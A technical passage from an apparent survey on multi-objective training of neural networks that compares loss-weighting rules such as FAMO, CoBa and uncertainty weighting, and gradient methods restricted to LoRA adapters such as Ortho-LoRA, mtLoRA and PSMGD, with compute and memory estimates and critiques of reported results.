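On separate data, per-objective gradients add no arithmetic, while FAMO still increases it by a third, so FAMO's only advantage is memory. It stores one gradient and a few lists of $K$ numbers, and its extra pass needn't keep activations. Under ZeRO stage 3, the GPUs must gather the parameters once more for that pass, which raises communication from $3P$ to $4P$ numbers per step, compared with $(2K+1)P$ for a multi-gradient method on shared data.

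Measured times don't show the extra third. Liu and colleagues report negligible overhead on their small networks, where a forward pass may take little time compared with other work. In *CoBa*, Gong, Yu and colleagues (2024) found FAMO only 1.9% slower than equal weighting on a 13-billion-parameter model, a difference probably too small to include a full second pass. They say FAMO reuses intermediate computations. It could do that by taking the "after" losses from the next training batch, which needs no extra pass but brings back the noise between batches.

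Mixed precision adds another source of noise in large models. Suppose Adam moves a parameter of 0.02 by 0.00001. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, neighbouring numbers near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so only about one in twelve such parameters changes in the copy that the forward pass uses. The measured drop in loss therefore depends partly on rounding.

### Uncertainty, averaging and chance

FAMO belongs to a family of loss-weighting rules that Chen and colleagues list in their survey. Most of these rules need only the losses that training computes anyway, so they take almost the same compute as equal weighting.

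Uncertainty weighting learns a scale $s_i$ for each objective along with the model, by minimising

$$\sum_i \Big( \frac{L_i}{2 s_i^2} + \log s_i \Big) .$$

For fixed losses, the best choice is $s_i^2 = L_i$. Substituting it back leaves half the sum of the log losses, plus a constant. Once the scales have settled, uncertainty weighting is therefore equivalent to training on $\sum_i \log L_i$, which weights each objective in proportion to $1/L_i$. FAMO weights them the same way whenever its $z_i$ are equal. Liu and colleagues show that, with vanishingly small step sizes, the minima of $\sum_i \log L_i$ are fixed points of FAMO, because the decay eventually returns the $\xi_i$ to zero.

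Dynamic weight averaging compares each objective's last two losses. With $\omega_i$ the newer loss divided by the older one and $T$ a temperature, its weights are

$$\lambda_i = \frac{K\, e^{\omega_i / T}}{\sum_j e^{\omega_j / T}} .$$

The ratios are usually close to 1, so the weights barely move. If one loss has fallen by 10% and another by 1%, the weights at $T = 1$ are 0.96 and 1.04. The rule also doesn't correct for differences in the losses' units, because it multiplies the raw losses by these weights.

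Random weighting draws new weights at every step and normalises them. It uses no information about progress, so it is a useful control for the other methods.

### Results on images and molecules

Liu and colleagues tested FAMO on the four benchmarks from their timing comparison. The score is the average percentage by which a method does worse than separate networks trained on one task each. A negative score means that joint training helped.

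| Method | NYU-v2 (3 tasks) | CityScapes (2) | QM-9 (11) | CelebA (40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 5.59 | 14.11 | 177.6 | 4.15 |
| Sum of log losses | 4.39 | 14.11 | 77.8 | 7.20 |
| Random weighting | 7.78 | 24.38 | 203.8 | 1.46 |
| Dynamic weight averaging | 3.57 | 21.45 | 175.3 | 3.20 |
| Uncertainty weighting | 4.05 | 5.89 | 108.0 | 3.23 |
| Nash-MTL | −4.04 | 6.82 | 62.0 | 2.84 |
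| FAMO | −4.10 | 8.13 | 58.5 | 1.21 |
| FAMO's standard error | 0.39 | 1.98 | 3.26 | 0.24 |

The paper's table swaps the CelebA headings for mean rank and average drop, so the 4.72 for FAMO and 4.97 for Nash-MTL listed as average drops are actually mean ranks. As printed, the table gives MGDA an impossible mean rank of 14.85 among twelve methods, and the appendix lists FAMO's average drop as 1.21. The CityScapes results probably contain a copying error too, because equal weights and the sum of log losses have identical results on every measure but different mean ranks.

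FAMO and Nash-MTL are about equal on the first three benchmarks, where the gaps are close to or below FAMO's standard error over three runs. FAMO is clearly better than Nash-MTL on CelebA, but random weighting comes within about one standard error of FAMO there, and IMTL-G, which computes separate gradients, reaches 0.84.

Much of FAMO's lead over equal weights on QM-9 comes from correcting for differences in units. The eleven molecular properties have very different scales, and the rules that ignore scale all score above 175. Taking logarithms alone brings the score down to 77.8, and FAMO's adaptive weights account for the rest. Language-model objectives often have losses in the same units, such as cross-entropy per token, so they would gain less from this correction. The networks and datasets are also far smaller than those used for language models. NYU-v2, for example, has only 1,449 images.

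Liu and colleagues had to tune the decay for each benchmark, choosing among three values, and CityScapes required the largest. One of its losses starts near zero, where a small change in the weights causes a large change in relative improvement.

Liu and colleagues also trained a shared policy on ten robot tasks with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. FAMO succeeded 83% of the time, the same as CAGrad, compared with 77% for uncertainty weighting and 49% for equal weights. Nash-MTL reached 91% in its own paper but 80% when Liu and colleagues reran it. In the project's code repository, they describe the reinforcement-learning results as still under test.

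### CoBa: weights from validation losses

Favouring objectives whose losses fall slowly can go wrong in fine-tuning. A loss may be falling slowly because the model has begun to overfit that objective's data, and more weight makes the overfitting worse. Cross-entropy on text also has a floor above zero, since no model can predict every next word. A loss of 2.0 with a floor of 1.9 can fall by at most 5%, so FAMO would keep raising its weight unless the user knew the floor and subtracted it.

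CoBa, the convergence balancer of Gong and colleagues, tries to distinguish slow objectives from overfitted ones. At each step it runs one validation batch forward, divides each objective's validation loss by its starting value, and fits a straight line to the recent history. The slope $a_i$ is negative while the objective improves. CoBa then computes two scores, each passed through a softmax over the $K$ objectives:

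$$\text{relative: } \frac{K a_i}{\sum_j |a_j|} , \qquad \text{absolute: } \frac{-N a_i}{\sum_{\text{last } N} |a_i|} .$$

The relative score is highest for the objective that improves most slowly. The absolute score compares each objective's slope with its own last $N$ slopes and is higher for objectives that are still improving as before.

Suppose objective 1 has a steady slope of $-3$ and objective 2 a slope of $-1$. The relative score gives them weights of 0.27 and 0.73. If objective 2 begins to overfit and its slope turns to $+1$, the relative score wrongly raises its weight to 0.88, while the absolute score gives it 0.12. A divergence factor, computed from the largest slope among the objectives, sets how much each score counts. Only the relative score counts while every objective keeps improving, and the balance shifts towards the absolute score when one of them stalls.

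Gong and colleagues fine-tuned CodeLlama-13B-Python to complete code in five programming languages. The score in the table is the average percentage of problems the model solved on its first attempt.

| Method | Minutes per epoch | Increase over equal weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 188.93 | | 49.5 |
| FAMO | 192.53 | 2% | 50.0 |
| Loss-balanced task weighting | 195.28 | 3% | 50.1 |
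| CoBa | 230.20 | 22% | 52.9 |
| FAMO on validation losses | 335.82 | 78% | 50.2 |

Loss-balanced task weighting sets each task's weight to the ratio of its current loss to its initial loss, raised to a power. CoBa's 22% overhead is somewhat less than the third that a full extra forward pass would add. FAMO on validation losses is much slower because, by Gong and colleagues' count, it needs an extra backward pass as well as an extra forward pass.

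If each language has 164 problems, as in the standard HumanEval test, FAMO's half-point gain over equal weights amounts to only about four problems out of 820, compared with about 28 for CoBa. CoBa also scored highest on Phi-1.5, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, at 29.4, compared with 27.6 for equal weights and 27.8 for FAMO. On questions in up to nine natural languages, FAMO generally did poorly, which Gong and colleagues attribute mainly to its sensitivity to the decay.

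These experiments don't include MGDA, PCGrad or any other method that combines full per-objective gradients. Because the five languages have separate data, such a method would mainly have needed more memory, to hold four extra gradients of 26 GB each before sharding. CoBa avoids using that memory but takes 22% more time. Gong and colleagues say that it balances convergence speed and doesn't guarantee the best result for conflicting objectives.

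### MFTCoder and later uses in language models

The FAMO repository cites MFTCoder, a framework for fine-tuning code models, as a case where FAMO improved a large language model. *MFTCoder* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of FAMO that uses validation losses. But its main comparison, on a 13-billion-parameter model and five coding tasks, uses a simpler loss that averages over the tokens of each task and then weights all tasks equally. With this loss, the model solved 60.4% of HumanEval problems, compared with 57.9% after training on the mixed data. This is evidence for balancing tasks of different sizes, but it doesn't test FAMO.

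Later projects have mostly used simpler rules. *LLM4WM* (2025), which adapts a language model to several tasks in wireless communication, uses dynamic weight averaging and updates the weights once per epoch. Its losses include cross-entropy and normalised squared error, so it could matter that the rule does not depend on the losses' units.

*Is Text All You Need?* (2026) trains a language model on speech and weights each task by its smoothed loss relative to its initial loss. A task whose loss has halved gets half the weight of one that hasn't improved. The weights start to change after 1,000 steps and stay between 0.2 and 5, which limits the damage from a misleading loss. Training took about 150 H100 GPU-hours, and the weighting rule should account for a negligible share of that time because it needs no extra passes.

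FAMO's second loss measurement would add proportionally more computation in training without backward passes. Zeroth-order methods estimate the gradient from changes in the loss, commonly with two forward passes per step, so a third would increase the number of passes by half. *MaZO* (2025), which fine-tunes language models by zeroth-order optimisation, describes both FAMO and CoBa as ways to weight tasks.

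*LDC-MTL* (2025), a successor to FAMO, aims to control the discrepancy between losses directly. On FAMO's two-parameter toy problem, it reports that equal weighting and MGDA miss the balanced points, while FAMO reaches them "to some extent". Results on a toy problem don't establish which rule would do better on a language model.

### Why PPO losses don't fit

FAMO takes the logarithm of each loss, so every loss must be positive, but PPO's policy loss can be zero or negative. At the first update after generation, it equals minus the average advantage. Many implementations shift the advantages in each batch to average zero, which makes this loss zero however good the policy is. After an update it may be $-0.02$, and it returns to zero with the next rollouts. In TorchJD's version of FAMO, a loss below its lower bound, which is zero by default, produces an invalid number.

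The other loss-based rules fail on negative losses in different ways. In uncertainty weighting, a negative loss lets the objective fall without limit as $s_i$ approaches zero. *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines PPO with language losses and weights each loss by the inverse of its previous value. As written, a policy loss of $-0.02$ would get a weight of $-50$, so the next step would train against the policy objective. The paper reports that this weighting worked best in its experiments, so the code may differ from the formula.

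Subtracting a lower bound makes the losses positive, and Liu and colleagues recommend it when a bound is known. Their toy problem has losses as low as about $-20$. For PPO, any bound is close to arbitrary, and the choice implicitly weights the objective. If two losses are zero and the user picks bounds of $-1$ and $-10$, FAMO starts with ten times more weight on the first objective than on the second.

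Leaving out the logarithms works better. On the same rollouts, the drop in each PPO loss after an update approximates $\eta\, g_i^\top d$, whatever the sign or starting value of the loss. The program could use these drops to approximate MGDA itself, which Liu and colleagues note is almost the same procedure as FAMO. The extra forward pass would lengthen an RLHF step by about 10% if the policy update takes 30% of the step, compared with 40% for three exact gradients. PPO with several epochs already runs the same rollouts forward again and could reuse some of those passes to measure the drops. Clipping would distort the measurement once many tokens reach the clipping limit.

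This version would still balance the immediate gains on one batch, as MGDA does, rather than overall progress. To balance progress, a rule needs the rewards themselves and a target for each. If a program marks answers right or wrong, the failure rate, which is zero at best, is a natural substitute for the loss. A learned reward model has no such zero point. Adding 5 to all its scores leaves the advantages unchanged but alters every relative improvement.

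The measured success rate is also noisy. With 512 independent responses and a success rate of one half, its standard error is 2.2 percentage points, far more than a gain of 0.1 points from a single update. Answering the same prompts before and after each update would repeat the generation stage and still leave sampling noise. Averaging over 100 steps would be precise enough, since the error would fall to about 0.2 points while the gain grew to 10, but the weights could then respond only about once every 100 steps.

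## Restricting the gradients to low-rank adapters

Per-objective gradients take so much memory because each has one entry per trained parameter. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) typically trains less than 1% as many parameters as the model contains. A program can then store all $K$ gradients and apply MGDA, PCGrad or CAGrad to them exactly, without estimating anything from losses or advantages.

### What LoRA trains

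LoRA leaves each weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and trains two narrow matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product it adds:

$$W = W_0 + BA .$$

If $W_0$ maps $d_{\text{in}}$ inputs to $d_{\text{out}}$ outputs, then $A$ is an $r \times d_{\text{in}}$ matrix and $B$ is a $d_{\text{out}} \times r$ matrix. The rank $r$ is a small number such as 16. Implementations also multiply $BA$ by a constant, which the formulas here leave out.

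The pair has $r(d_{\text{in}} + d_{\text{out}})$ parameters. Each of Llama-2-7B's 32 blocks contains four attention matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 and three feed-forward matrices of 4,096 by 11,008. Rank 16 on all of them gives

$$32 \times 16 \times (4 \times 8{,}192 + 3 \times 15{,}104) \approx 40 \text{ million}$$

trained parameters, 0.6% of the model's 6.7 billion. The table uses the same byte counts as for full-parameter training and includes the frozen weights in the LoRA totals.

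| | All parameters | LoRA, rank 16 |
|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit gradient | 13.5 GB | 0.08 GB |
| Weights, gradients and optimiser state, one objective | 108 GB | 14.1 GB |
| The same, eight objectives | 202 GB | 14.7 GB |

Seven extra gradients add 94 GB to full training and about 0.6 GB to LoRA. Measurements with a single objective are consistent with this. For the same model, *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (2024) cites a drop in memory from about 60 GB to 23 GB, with the gradient accounting for 14 GB of the drop. These totals are lower than 108 GB, probably because the optimiser used fewer bytes per number. The original paper, *LoRA* (2021), reports a drop from 1.2 TB to 350 GB for GPT-3. The frozen weights, 175 billion parameters at two bytes each, account for nearly all of the remaining memory.

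GPUs also exchange much less data when they sum the gradients. Under ZeRO stage 3, however, they must still gather the frozen weights for every pass, so four objectives that share the same data need 2.5 times the traffic of an ordinary LoRA step.

### Arithmetic in the frozen layers

LoRA saves much less arithmetic than memory. As Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) explains, LoRA skips the multiplication that produces the weight gradient and adds much smaller ones for $A$ and $B$. It still needs the other multiplication in the backward pass, which carries the gradient through the frozen matrix to the adapters in lower layers.

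An ordinary LoRA step thus takes about $4Pn$ operations instead of $6Pn$, where $P$ counts the frozen model's parameters and $n$ the tokens. The rank-16 adapters add about 1% to this. With shared data, the forward pass takes $2Pn$ and each of the $K$ backward passes takes another $2Pn$, so the step grows by the factor

$$\frac{2 + 2K}{4} .$$

| Objectives | All parameters | Relative to one objective | LoRA | Relative to one objective |
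|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6Pn$ | 1 | $4Pn$ | 1 |
| 3 | $14Pn$ | 2.33 | $8Pn$ | 2.0 |
| 8 | $34Pn$ | 5.67 | $18Pn$ | 4.5 |

So eight objectives with LoRA still take three times as much arithmetic as ordinary training of the whole model.

Recomputing the activations in every backward pass raises the ratio to $(2 + 4K)/6$, the same as for full training without recomputation. Long sequences also raise it, because freezing the weights doesn't reduce the computation for attention's comparisons between tokens. With sequences of 32,768 tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers, the ratio for eight objectives is about 5.3 rather than 4.5.

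In RLHF, LoRA shortens the policy update but not generation, so the extra backward passes lengthen each step by a smaller percentage than in full-parameter training. Suppose a full-parameter update takes 30% of a step and LoRA cuts the update time by a third. Computing three separate gradients then lengthens the LoRA step by 22%, compared with 40% for full-parameter training.

Per-objective gradients add the least overhead when each objective has its own data. They then require no extra arithmetic, with or without LoRA, and with LoRA they also take hardly any extra memory.

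### Conflict inside the adapter's subspace

Let $\Gamma_i = \partial L_i / \partial W$ be the full gradient of objective $i$ for one weight matrix, arranged in the same shape as $W$. Small changes $dA$ and $dB$ move the weights by $dW = dB\,A + B\,dA$, and the loss changes by the inner product of $\Gamma_i$ with $dW$. Following these steps, *Rethinking Adapter Placement* (2026) derives

$$\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial A} = B^\top \Gamma_i , \qquad \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial B} = \Gamma_i A^\top .$$

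For one adapter, the entry of the Gram matrix is then

$$g_i^\top g_j = \langle B^\top \Gamma_i,\, B^\top \Gamma_j \rangle + \langle \Gamma_i A^\top,\, \Gamma_j A^\top \rangle ,$$

where the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding them up. A full-parameter method would use $\langle \Gamma_i, \Gamma_j \rangle$. Only the parts of the full gradients that lie along the columns of $B$ or the rows of $A$ count towards the adapter's version.

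For example, suppose a layer has two inputs and one output, with $A = (1, 0)$ and $B = 0$. A small step from this point can change only the first weight.

| $\Gamma_1$ | $\Gamma_2$ | Full inner product | Adapter inner product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| (1, 2) | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

In the upper row, the full gradients conflict over a weight that the adapter can't move, and both objectives improve if the adapter follows either gradient. Applying PCGrad to the full gradients would needlessly remove part of the update here, and in the lower row it would miss a real conflict. When only the adapter trains, the inner products of the adapter's gradients are therefore the right ones to use. MGDA's guarantee that no objective gets worse then holds for a small plain gradient step on $A$ and $B$.

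Restricting the gradients to the adapter can make training stop early. If both full gradients were $(0, 1)$, both adapter gradients would be zero. The adapter would then be Pareto stationary, even though changing the second weight would help both objectives.

The adapter's inner products are a biased estimate of conflict in the full model. The bias is smallest at the start of training, when $A$ is random. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) shows that a random projection of high enough rank roughly preserves inner products. Even then, the estimate gives matrices unequal weight. Under the common initialisation, which Thinking Machines used, the entries of $A$ are proportional to $1/\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}}$, so in Llama-2-7B a feed-forward matrix with 11,008 inputs counts for only 37% as much as one with 4,096. During training, $A$ and $B$ also turn towards directions that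 have already proved useful, so they no longer give a random sample of the full gradient.

Writing the update as a product of $B$ and $A$ creates a further problem. In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) points out that doubling $B$ and halving $A$ leaves the model unchanged but doubles the gradient of $A$ and halves the gradient of $B$. Suppose the inner product of two objectives' gradients has an $A$ part of $-1$ and a $B$ part of 2. The total is 1, so the objectives agree. After the rescaling, the parts are $-4$ and 0.5, and the total of $-3.5$ indicates a conflict in the same model. Each result is correct for the gradient step that would follow, because the two steps differ, but neither is much evidence about whether the tasks themselves conflict. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026), which measures gradient cosines while training a model with DPO on one preference after another,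 accordingly treats them as a diagnostic of the adapter and not of the full model.

### When one matrix starts at zero

LoRA normally starts with $B = 0$, so that the adapted model is identical to the original. The gradient of $A$ is $B^\top \Gamma_i$, which is then zero for every objective, so the Gram matrix on the first step depends only on the gradients of $B$. These zero gradients have also caused problems in other uses of adapter gradients. *Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting* (2026) notes that any ranking of parameters by gradient at initialisation gives every entry of $A$ a score of zero.

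The imbalance lasts for a while. With 4,096 inputs, the entries of $A$ start at a typical size of 0.009. If Adam moves each entry of $B$ by 0.0002 per step, the entries of $B$ need about 45 steps in a constant direction to reach that size. The imbalance may later reverse, since Thinking Machines found that $B$ stretched vectors more than $A$ did by the end of its longer runs. Two objectives could therefore seem to conflict more or less as training continues just because the relative weight of the two parts has shifted.

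A multi-gradient method that recomputes its objective weights at every step needs no adjustment for the zero gradient of $A$ on the first step, because $A$ doesn't move on that step. A method that measures conflict once and keeps the result should wait until the adapter has trained briefly. *GradientSpace* (2025), which groups training examples by their adapter gradients, first trains the adapter on a random 5% of the data. Another option is an initialisation such as PiSSA, which builds both matrices from the largest singular values of the original weights, so neither starts at zero.

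### Ortho-LoRA

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply PCGrad to adapters in *Disentangling Task Conflicts in Multi-Task LoRA via Orthogonal Gradient Projection*. Their method, Ortho-LoRA, tests for and projects conflicting gradients separately for $A$ and $B$. They argue that a conflict in $A$ concerns which features to extract from the input, while a conflict in $B$ concerns how to use those features.

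Testing $A$ and $B$ separately also has an advantage that the paper doesn't mention. Doubling $B$ and halving $A$ multiplies every task's gradient for a given matrix by the same factor, so the sign of the test and the relative size of the projection stay the same. When only one layer is rescaled, this holds only if the tests also run layer by layer, which the pseudocode doesn't specify.

The experiments use RoBERTa-base, a model with 125 million parameters, on three classification tasks: MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another), QQP (whether two questions mean the same) and SST-2 (whether a review is positive). The adapters have rank 8 and are applied to the query and value matrices of the attention layers. The table shows the F1 score for QQP and accuracy for the other two tasks.

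| Training | MNLI | QQP | SST-2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter per task | 87.4 | 88.1 | 94.2 | 89.9 |
| Shared adapter, summed losses | 85.9 | 86.5 | 92.8 | 88.4 |
| Shared adapter, Ortho-LoRA | 87.1 | 87.9 | 93.9 | 89.6 |

Sharing an adapter lowers performance by 1.5 points, and Ortho-LoRA recovers 1.2 of them, or 80%. Yang and colleagues claim 95% in the abstract. They don't report the spread over repeated runs. They also don't compare Ortho-LoRA with ordinary PCGrad on the whole adapter, tuned loss weights or loss-based rules such as FAMO, so the experiment doesn't show whether splitting $A$ from $B$ helps, or whether a method with one backward pass would have done as well.

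Ortho-LoRA took 1.4 times as long as joint training. Yang and colleagues say the time to compute gradients grows roughly in proportion to the number of tasks. But each task has its own examples, so the amount of arithmetic shouldn't grow. The extra 40% more likely comes from the projection loop and from running several small passes on a small model, which uses the GPU inefficiently. Both should take a smaller share of the time in a model with billions of parameters.

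They add that Ortho-LoRA reached its best score two epochs earlier than joint training. Because each of its epochs takes 1.4 times as long, it saves time overall only if joint training peaks before its seventh epoch. They trained for ten epochs and don't report when either method peaked.

### Does a low rank make conflict worse?

Yang and colleagues think conflicts between objectives are harder to get around with a low-rank adapter than with full training, because the adapter has fewer directions in which to do so. They tested four ranks.

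| Rank | Summed losses | Ortho-LoRA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 87.8 | 89.1 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 88.4 | 89.6 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 88.9 | 89.8 | 0.9 |
| 32 | 89.2 | 89.9 | 0.7 |

The gain shrinks as the rank rises, which fits their explanation but also fits a simpler one, that scores close to 90 leave less room to improve. They don't report gradient cosines at any rank, or single-task scores at ranks other than 8. Either would help distinguish between the two explanations.

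The number of dimensions can't by itself be the cause. Even at rank 8, the adapters have about 295,000 parameters, and two random directions in a space that large are almost perpendicular. A low rank makes the initial random projection noisier, which would turn some weak agreements between tasks into conflicts but also hide some weak conflicts.

Raising the adapter rank is a low-compute alternative to Ortho-LoRA because it needs only a single backward pass and no projection. Joint training at rank 32 scored 0.8 points higher than at rank 8, which is two thirds of Ortho-LoRA's gain.

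Evidence from single-objective training suggests that where the adapters go matters more than their rank. Thinking Machines found that adapters on the attention matrices alone did worse than adapters on the feed-forward matrices, even with the same number of parameters. Ortho-LoRA's adapters are all on attention matrices, so better placement might reduce the loss from sharing. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, Thinking Machines matched full training with adapters of rank 1. For Llama-3.1-8B these have 3 million parameters, so a gradient would take 6 MB. Those runs used one reward for correct answers, and several competing rewards may need more capacity. In supervised training on large datasets, low-rank adapters fell behind full training once the data exceeded what they could store.

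### mtLoRA

Tian, Ledent and Sun (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Low-Rank Model Adaptation*, try to prevent conflict through the design of the adapters. Their method, mtLoRA, trains on one combined loss with one backward pass, so it isn't a multi-gradient method. All tasks share $A$, but there are several $B$ matrices, and a small network called a router sets the weight of each for a given input. A penalty discourages overlap between the $B$ matrices, mainly in their weaker directions, because the stronger ones tend to hold knowledge that the tasks share.

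mtLoRA's most important change is where it places the adapters. The baseline, HydraLoRA, puts them on the query and value matrices inside the attention layer. mtLoRA runs an adapter in parallel with a whole block, so the adapter's output doesn't pass through attention's softmax, where giving more attention to one token takes it away from others. The accuracy in the table is an average over two image and two language benchmarks, with 15 to 27 tasks each. The times are for LLaMA-2-7B on two GPUs, and every adapter has rank 16.

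| Method | Trained parameters | Minutes | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HydraLoRA | 75.5 million | 94.6 | 61.1 |
| With parallel adapters only | 37.7 million | 63.0 | 63.2 |
| Full mtLoRA | 39.8 million | 72.1 | 63.9 |

Placement accounts for 2.1 of the 2.8 points. Full mtLoRA takes 24% less time than the baseline, but the operation count fell by at most 15%, so Tian and colleagues attribute most of the speed-up to better use of the GPU.

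They use gradients only to check the explanation. In each of 5,000 iterations, they drew one example from each of two tasks and compared the adapter gradients. The average cosine was $-0.054$ with HydraLoRA's placement and $-0.013$ with parallel adapters, which they describe as a 76% reduction in conflict. The difference is small compared with the variation between pairs, which is about 0.2. If the cosines follow a bell curve, the share of pairs with negative cosines fell only from about 61% to 53%.

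A second measurement, in the appendix, suggests the opposite. On a different dataset, the average cosine was 0.579 for HydraLoRA and 0.540 for parallel adapters. Tian and colleagues interpret the lower figure as less conflict, but both figures are strongly positive, and by their own definition a lower cosine means more conflict. The gain in accuracy is fairly clear, but the evidence that it comes from less gradient conflict is weak. They tested only rank 16, so the results don't show whether a lower rank would increase the conflict.

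### Measuring conflict in only some of the layers

With shared data, a program can avoid most of the extra arithmetic by measuring conflict only near the output. Suppose it uses the adapters in the top $m$ of $M$ blocks. It carries each objective's gradient down through those blocks, solves for the weights, merges the $K$ gradients at the lower edge, and continues with a single pass. The step then grows by the factor

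$$1 + \frac{(K-1)\,m}{2M} .$$

For eight objectives and 32 blocks, this is 1.11 with one block, 1.88 with eight, and 4.5 with all 32. The saving depends on choosing the top blocks, because the backward pass must go through every block above a lower one to reach it. *UniPROT* (2026) goes further when comparing training examples and uses only the adapter on the value matrix of the last block.

The per-layer cosines from Tian and colleagues suggest that a few layers may not represent the rest. With HydraLoRA's placement, the average cosine between tasks was 0.824 in the last layer but 0.579 over all layers, so measuring only the last layer would overstate how compatible the tasks were. With parallel adapters, the two figures were much closer, at 0.516 and 0.540.

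Reinforcement learning may make the choice harder. Sawant (2026), in *When Gradient Importance Lies*, measured the length of the adapter gradients in each of 28 layers while training Qwen2.5-1.5B on school mathematics with GRPO. The gradients in the top layer were only 2.17 times as long as those in the bottom layer when ranked by length, and the top 30% of layers accounted for 35.7% of the total, compared with more than 80% in earlier work on supervised training. The last nine layers of the model accounted for 27%, so weights computed from them alone would ignore most of the gradient.

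This preliminary result comes from one model, one dataset and one random seed, and Sawant took the supervised figure from another paper instead of measuring it on the same model. He also measured the size of a single combined gradient, which could be spread evenly across layers even if two rewards conflict mostly in a few of them.

Sawant also found that giving a layer a higher rank raised its share of the gradient, with a correlation of up to 0.97. The formulas above predict most of this increase without the feedback loop he proposes, in which capacity attracts gradient. The gradient of $B$ has one column for each row of $A$, so its length should grow with about the square root of the rank. The table compares this prediction with his measurements, starting from each layer's share at rank 32.

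| Layer | Share at rank 32 | New rank | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.09% | 48 | 3.78% | 4.21% |
| 10 | 3.93% | 16 | 2.78% | 2.85% |
| 18 | 4.53% | 40 | 5.06% | 5.12% |
| 24 | 2.23% | 20 | 1.76% | 1.71% |

Sawant accepts that layers with more parameters can have longer gradients simply because of their size, but he argues that size isn't the whole explanation, because the pattern persists among weight matrices of the same size. However, the adapters on those matrices had different ranks, and therefore different numbers of trainable parameters. In a multi-gradient method, a layer with rank 48 therefore counts about three times as much in the Gram matrix as a similar layer with rank 16. This weighting is correct for computing the update, but comparing conflict between layers requires dividing by the rank first.

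## Computing fewer gradients, or only their inner products

LoRA makes each objective's gradient smaller by training fewer parameters. A program that trains the whole model can save compute or memory by reusing objective weights from earlier steps, computing gradients for only some of the objectives at each step, or computing the gradients' Gram matrix without storing the gradients themselves.

### Reusing the weights for many steps

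Suppose a program solves for the weights once every $\tau$ steps and keeps them in between. Only the solving steps need $K$ backward passes. The others run one pass from the weighted loss. On shared data, the average step then grows by the factor

$$1 + \frac{(K-1)\,\beta}{\tau} ,$$

where $\beta$ is again the share of an ordinary step that each further objective repeats, two thirds if the activations stay in memory.

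| Objectives | Every step | Every 10 steps | Every 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.00 | 1.20 | 1.02 |
| 8 | 5.67 | 1.47 | 1.05 |

Peak memory doesn't fall, because a solving step in the standard form still stores all $K$ gradients. When the objectives use separate data, there is no extra arithmetic to save, so reuse only reduces communication.

Navon and colleagues tried this with Nash-MTL on Meta-World MT10, the ten robot tasks from the FAMO experiments. *FAMO* reports the original success rates next to its own reproduction. The margins are standard errors over ten runs.

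| Weights solved | Original paper | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 0.91 ± 0.03 | 0.80 ± 0.13 |
| Every 50 steps | 0.85 ± 0.02 | 0.76 ± 0.10 |
| Every 100 steps | 0.87 ± 0.03 | 0.80 ± 0.12 |

In the original figures, solving for the weights less often lowers success by 4 to 6 points, or one to two standard errors, and an interval of 100 steps does better than one of 50. The reproduction is too noisy to detect a drop of that size. Equal weights reached only 0.49, so weights up to 99 steps old kept most of Nash-MTL's advantage. This suggests that much of the advantage comes from correcting imbalances that change slowly, such as differences in the scale of the losses, rather than from resolving conflicts in each batch. If so, well-chosen fixed weights might do as well, but the comparison doesn't include them.

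MGDA's guarantee quickly fails when old weights are reused. For the gradients $(1, 0)$ and $(-3, 1)$, MGDA's weights are 13/17 and 4/17. If the second gradient grows by a factor $s$ while the weights stay the same, the inner product of the update with the first gradient is $(13 - 12s)/17$. This is negative when $s$ exceeds 13/12, so growth of a little over 8% is enough to make objective 1 worse. Gradient lengths can easily vary by that much from one batch to the next. Reused weights can balance the objectives on average over many steps, but they don't guarantee that any particular step helps all of them.

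### PSMGD

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *PSMGD*, apply the same idea to MGDA. Their method, periodic stochastic multi-gradient descent, solves the min-norm problem every few steps and moves the old weights only part of the way to the new solution:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \alpha\,\lambda + (1 - \alpha)\,\hat\lambda .$$

Here $\hat\lambda$ is the new solution. Most of the experiments used $\alpha = 0.9$ and an interval of eight steps, and with these settings the weights need about 53 steps to move halfway to a new value. The multilingual fine-tuning runs of Hoang and colleagues lasted about 300 steps, so the weights would adapt slowly there.

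The table compares PSMGD with other methods on two of the FAMO benchmarks, QM-9 (molecules) and NYU-v2 (indoor scenes). Times are per epoch, relative to equal weights. The drop is again measured against separate networks.

| Method | QM-9 time | QM-9 drop | NYU-v2 time | NYU-v2 drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1.0 | 177.6 | 1.0 | 5.59 |
| MGDA | 7.6 | 120.5 | 2.5 | 1.38 |
| Nash-MTL | 5.0 | 62.0 | 2.6 | −4.04 |
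| FAMO | 1.2 | 58.5 | 1.2 | −4.10 |
| PSMGD | 1.3 | 92.4 | 1.4 | −3.62 |

PSMGD is much faster than MGDA and also more accurate, so matching MGDA's accuracy doesn't require solving for the weights at every step. PSMGD's smoothing may explain its higher accuracy, since MGDA's weights depend on the noise in each batch. FAMO is faster than PSMGD, and more accurate on both benchmarks. On QM-9, however, PSMGD reached a test loss of 75 in 64% of the time that equal weights took and 83% of the time that FAMO took. In an ablation on the same data, solving every 4 steps and every 8 steps led to nearly the same final loss, and longer intervals, up to 32, did worse.

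Xu and colleagues justify reusing MGDA's weights by showing that they barely change. On a task with two overlapping handwritten digits, most weights stayed between 0.4 and 0.6. This result would equally justify fixing both weights at 0.5, and no method was clearly more accurate than the others on this task.

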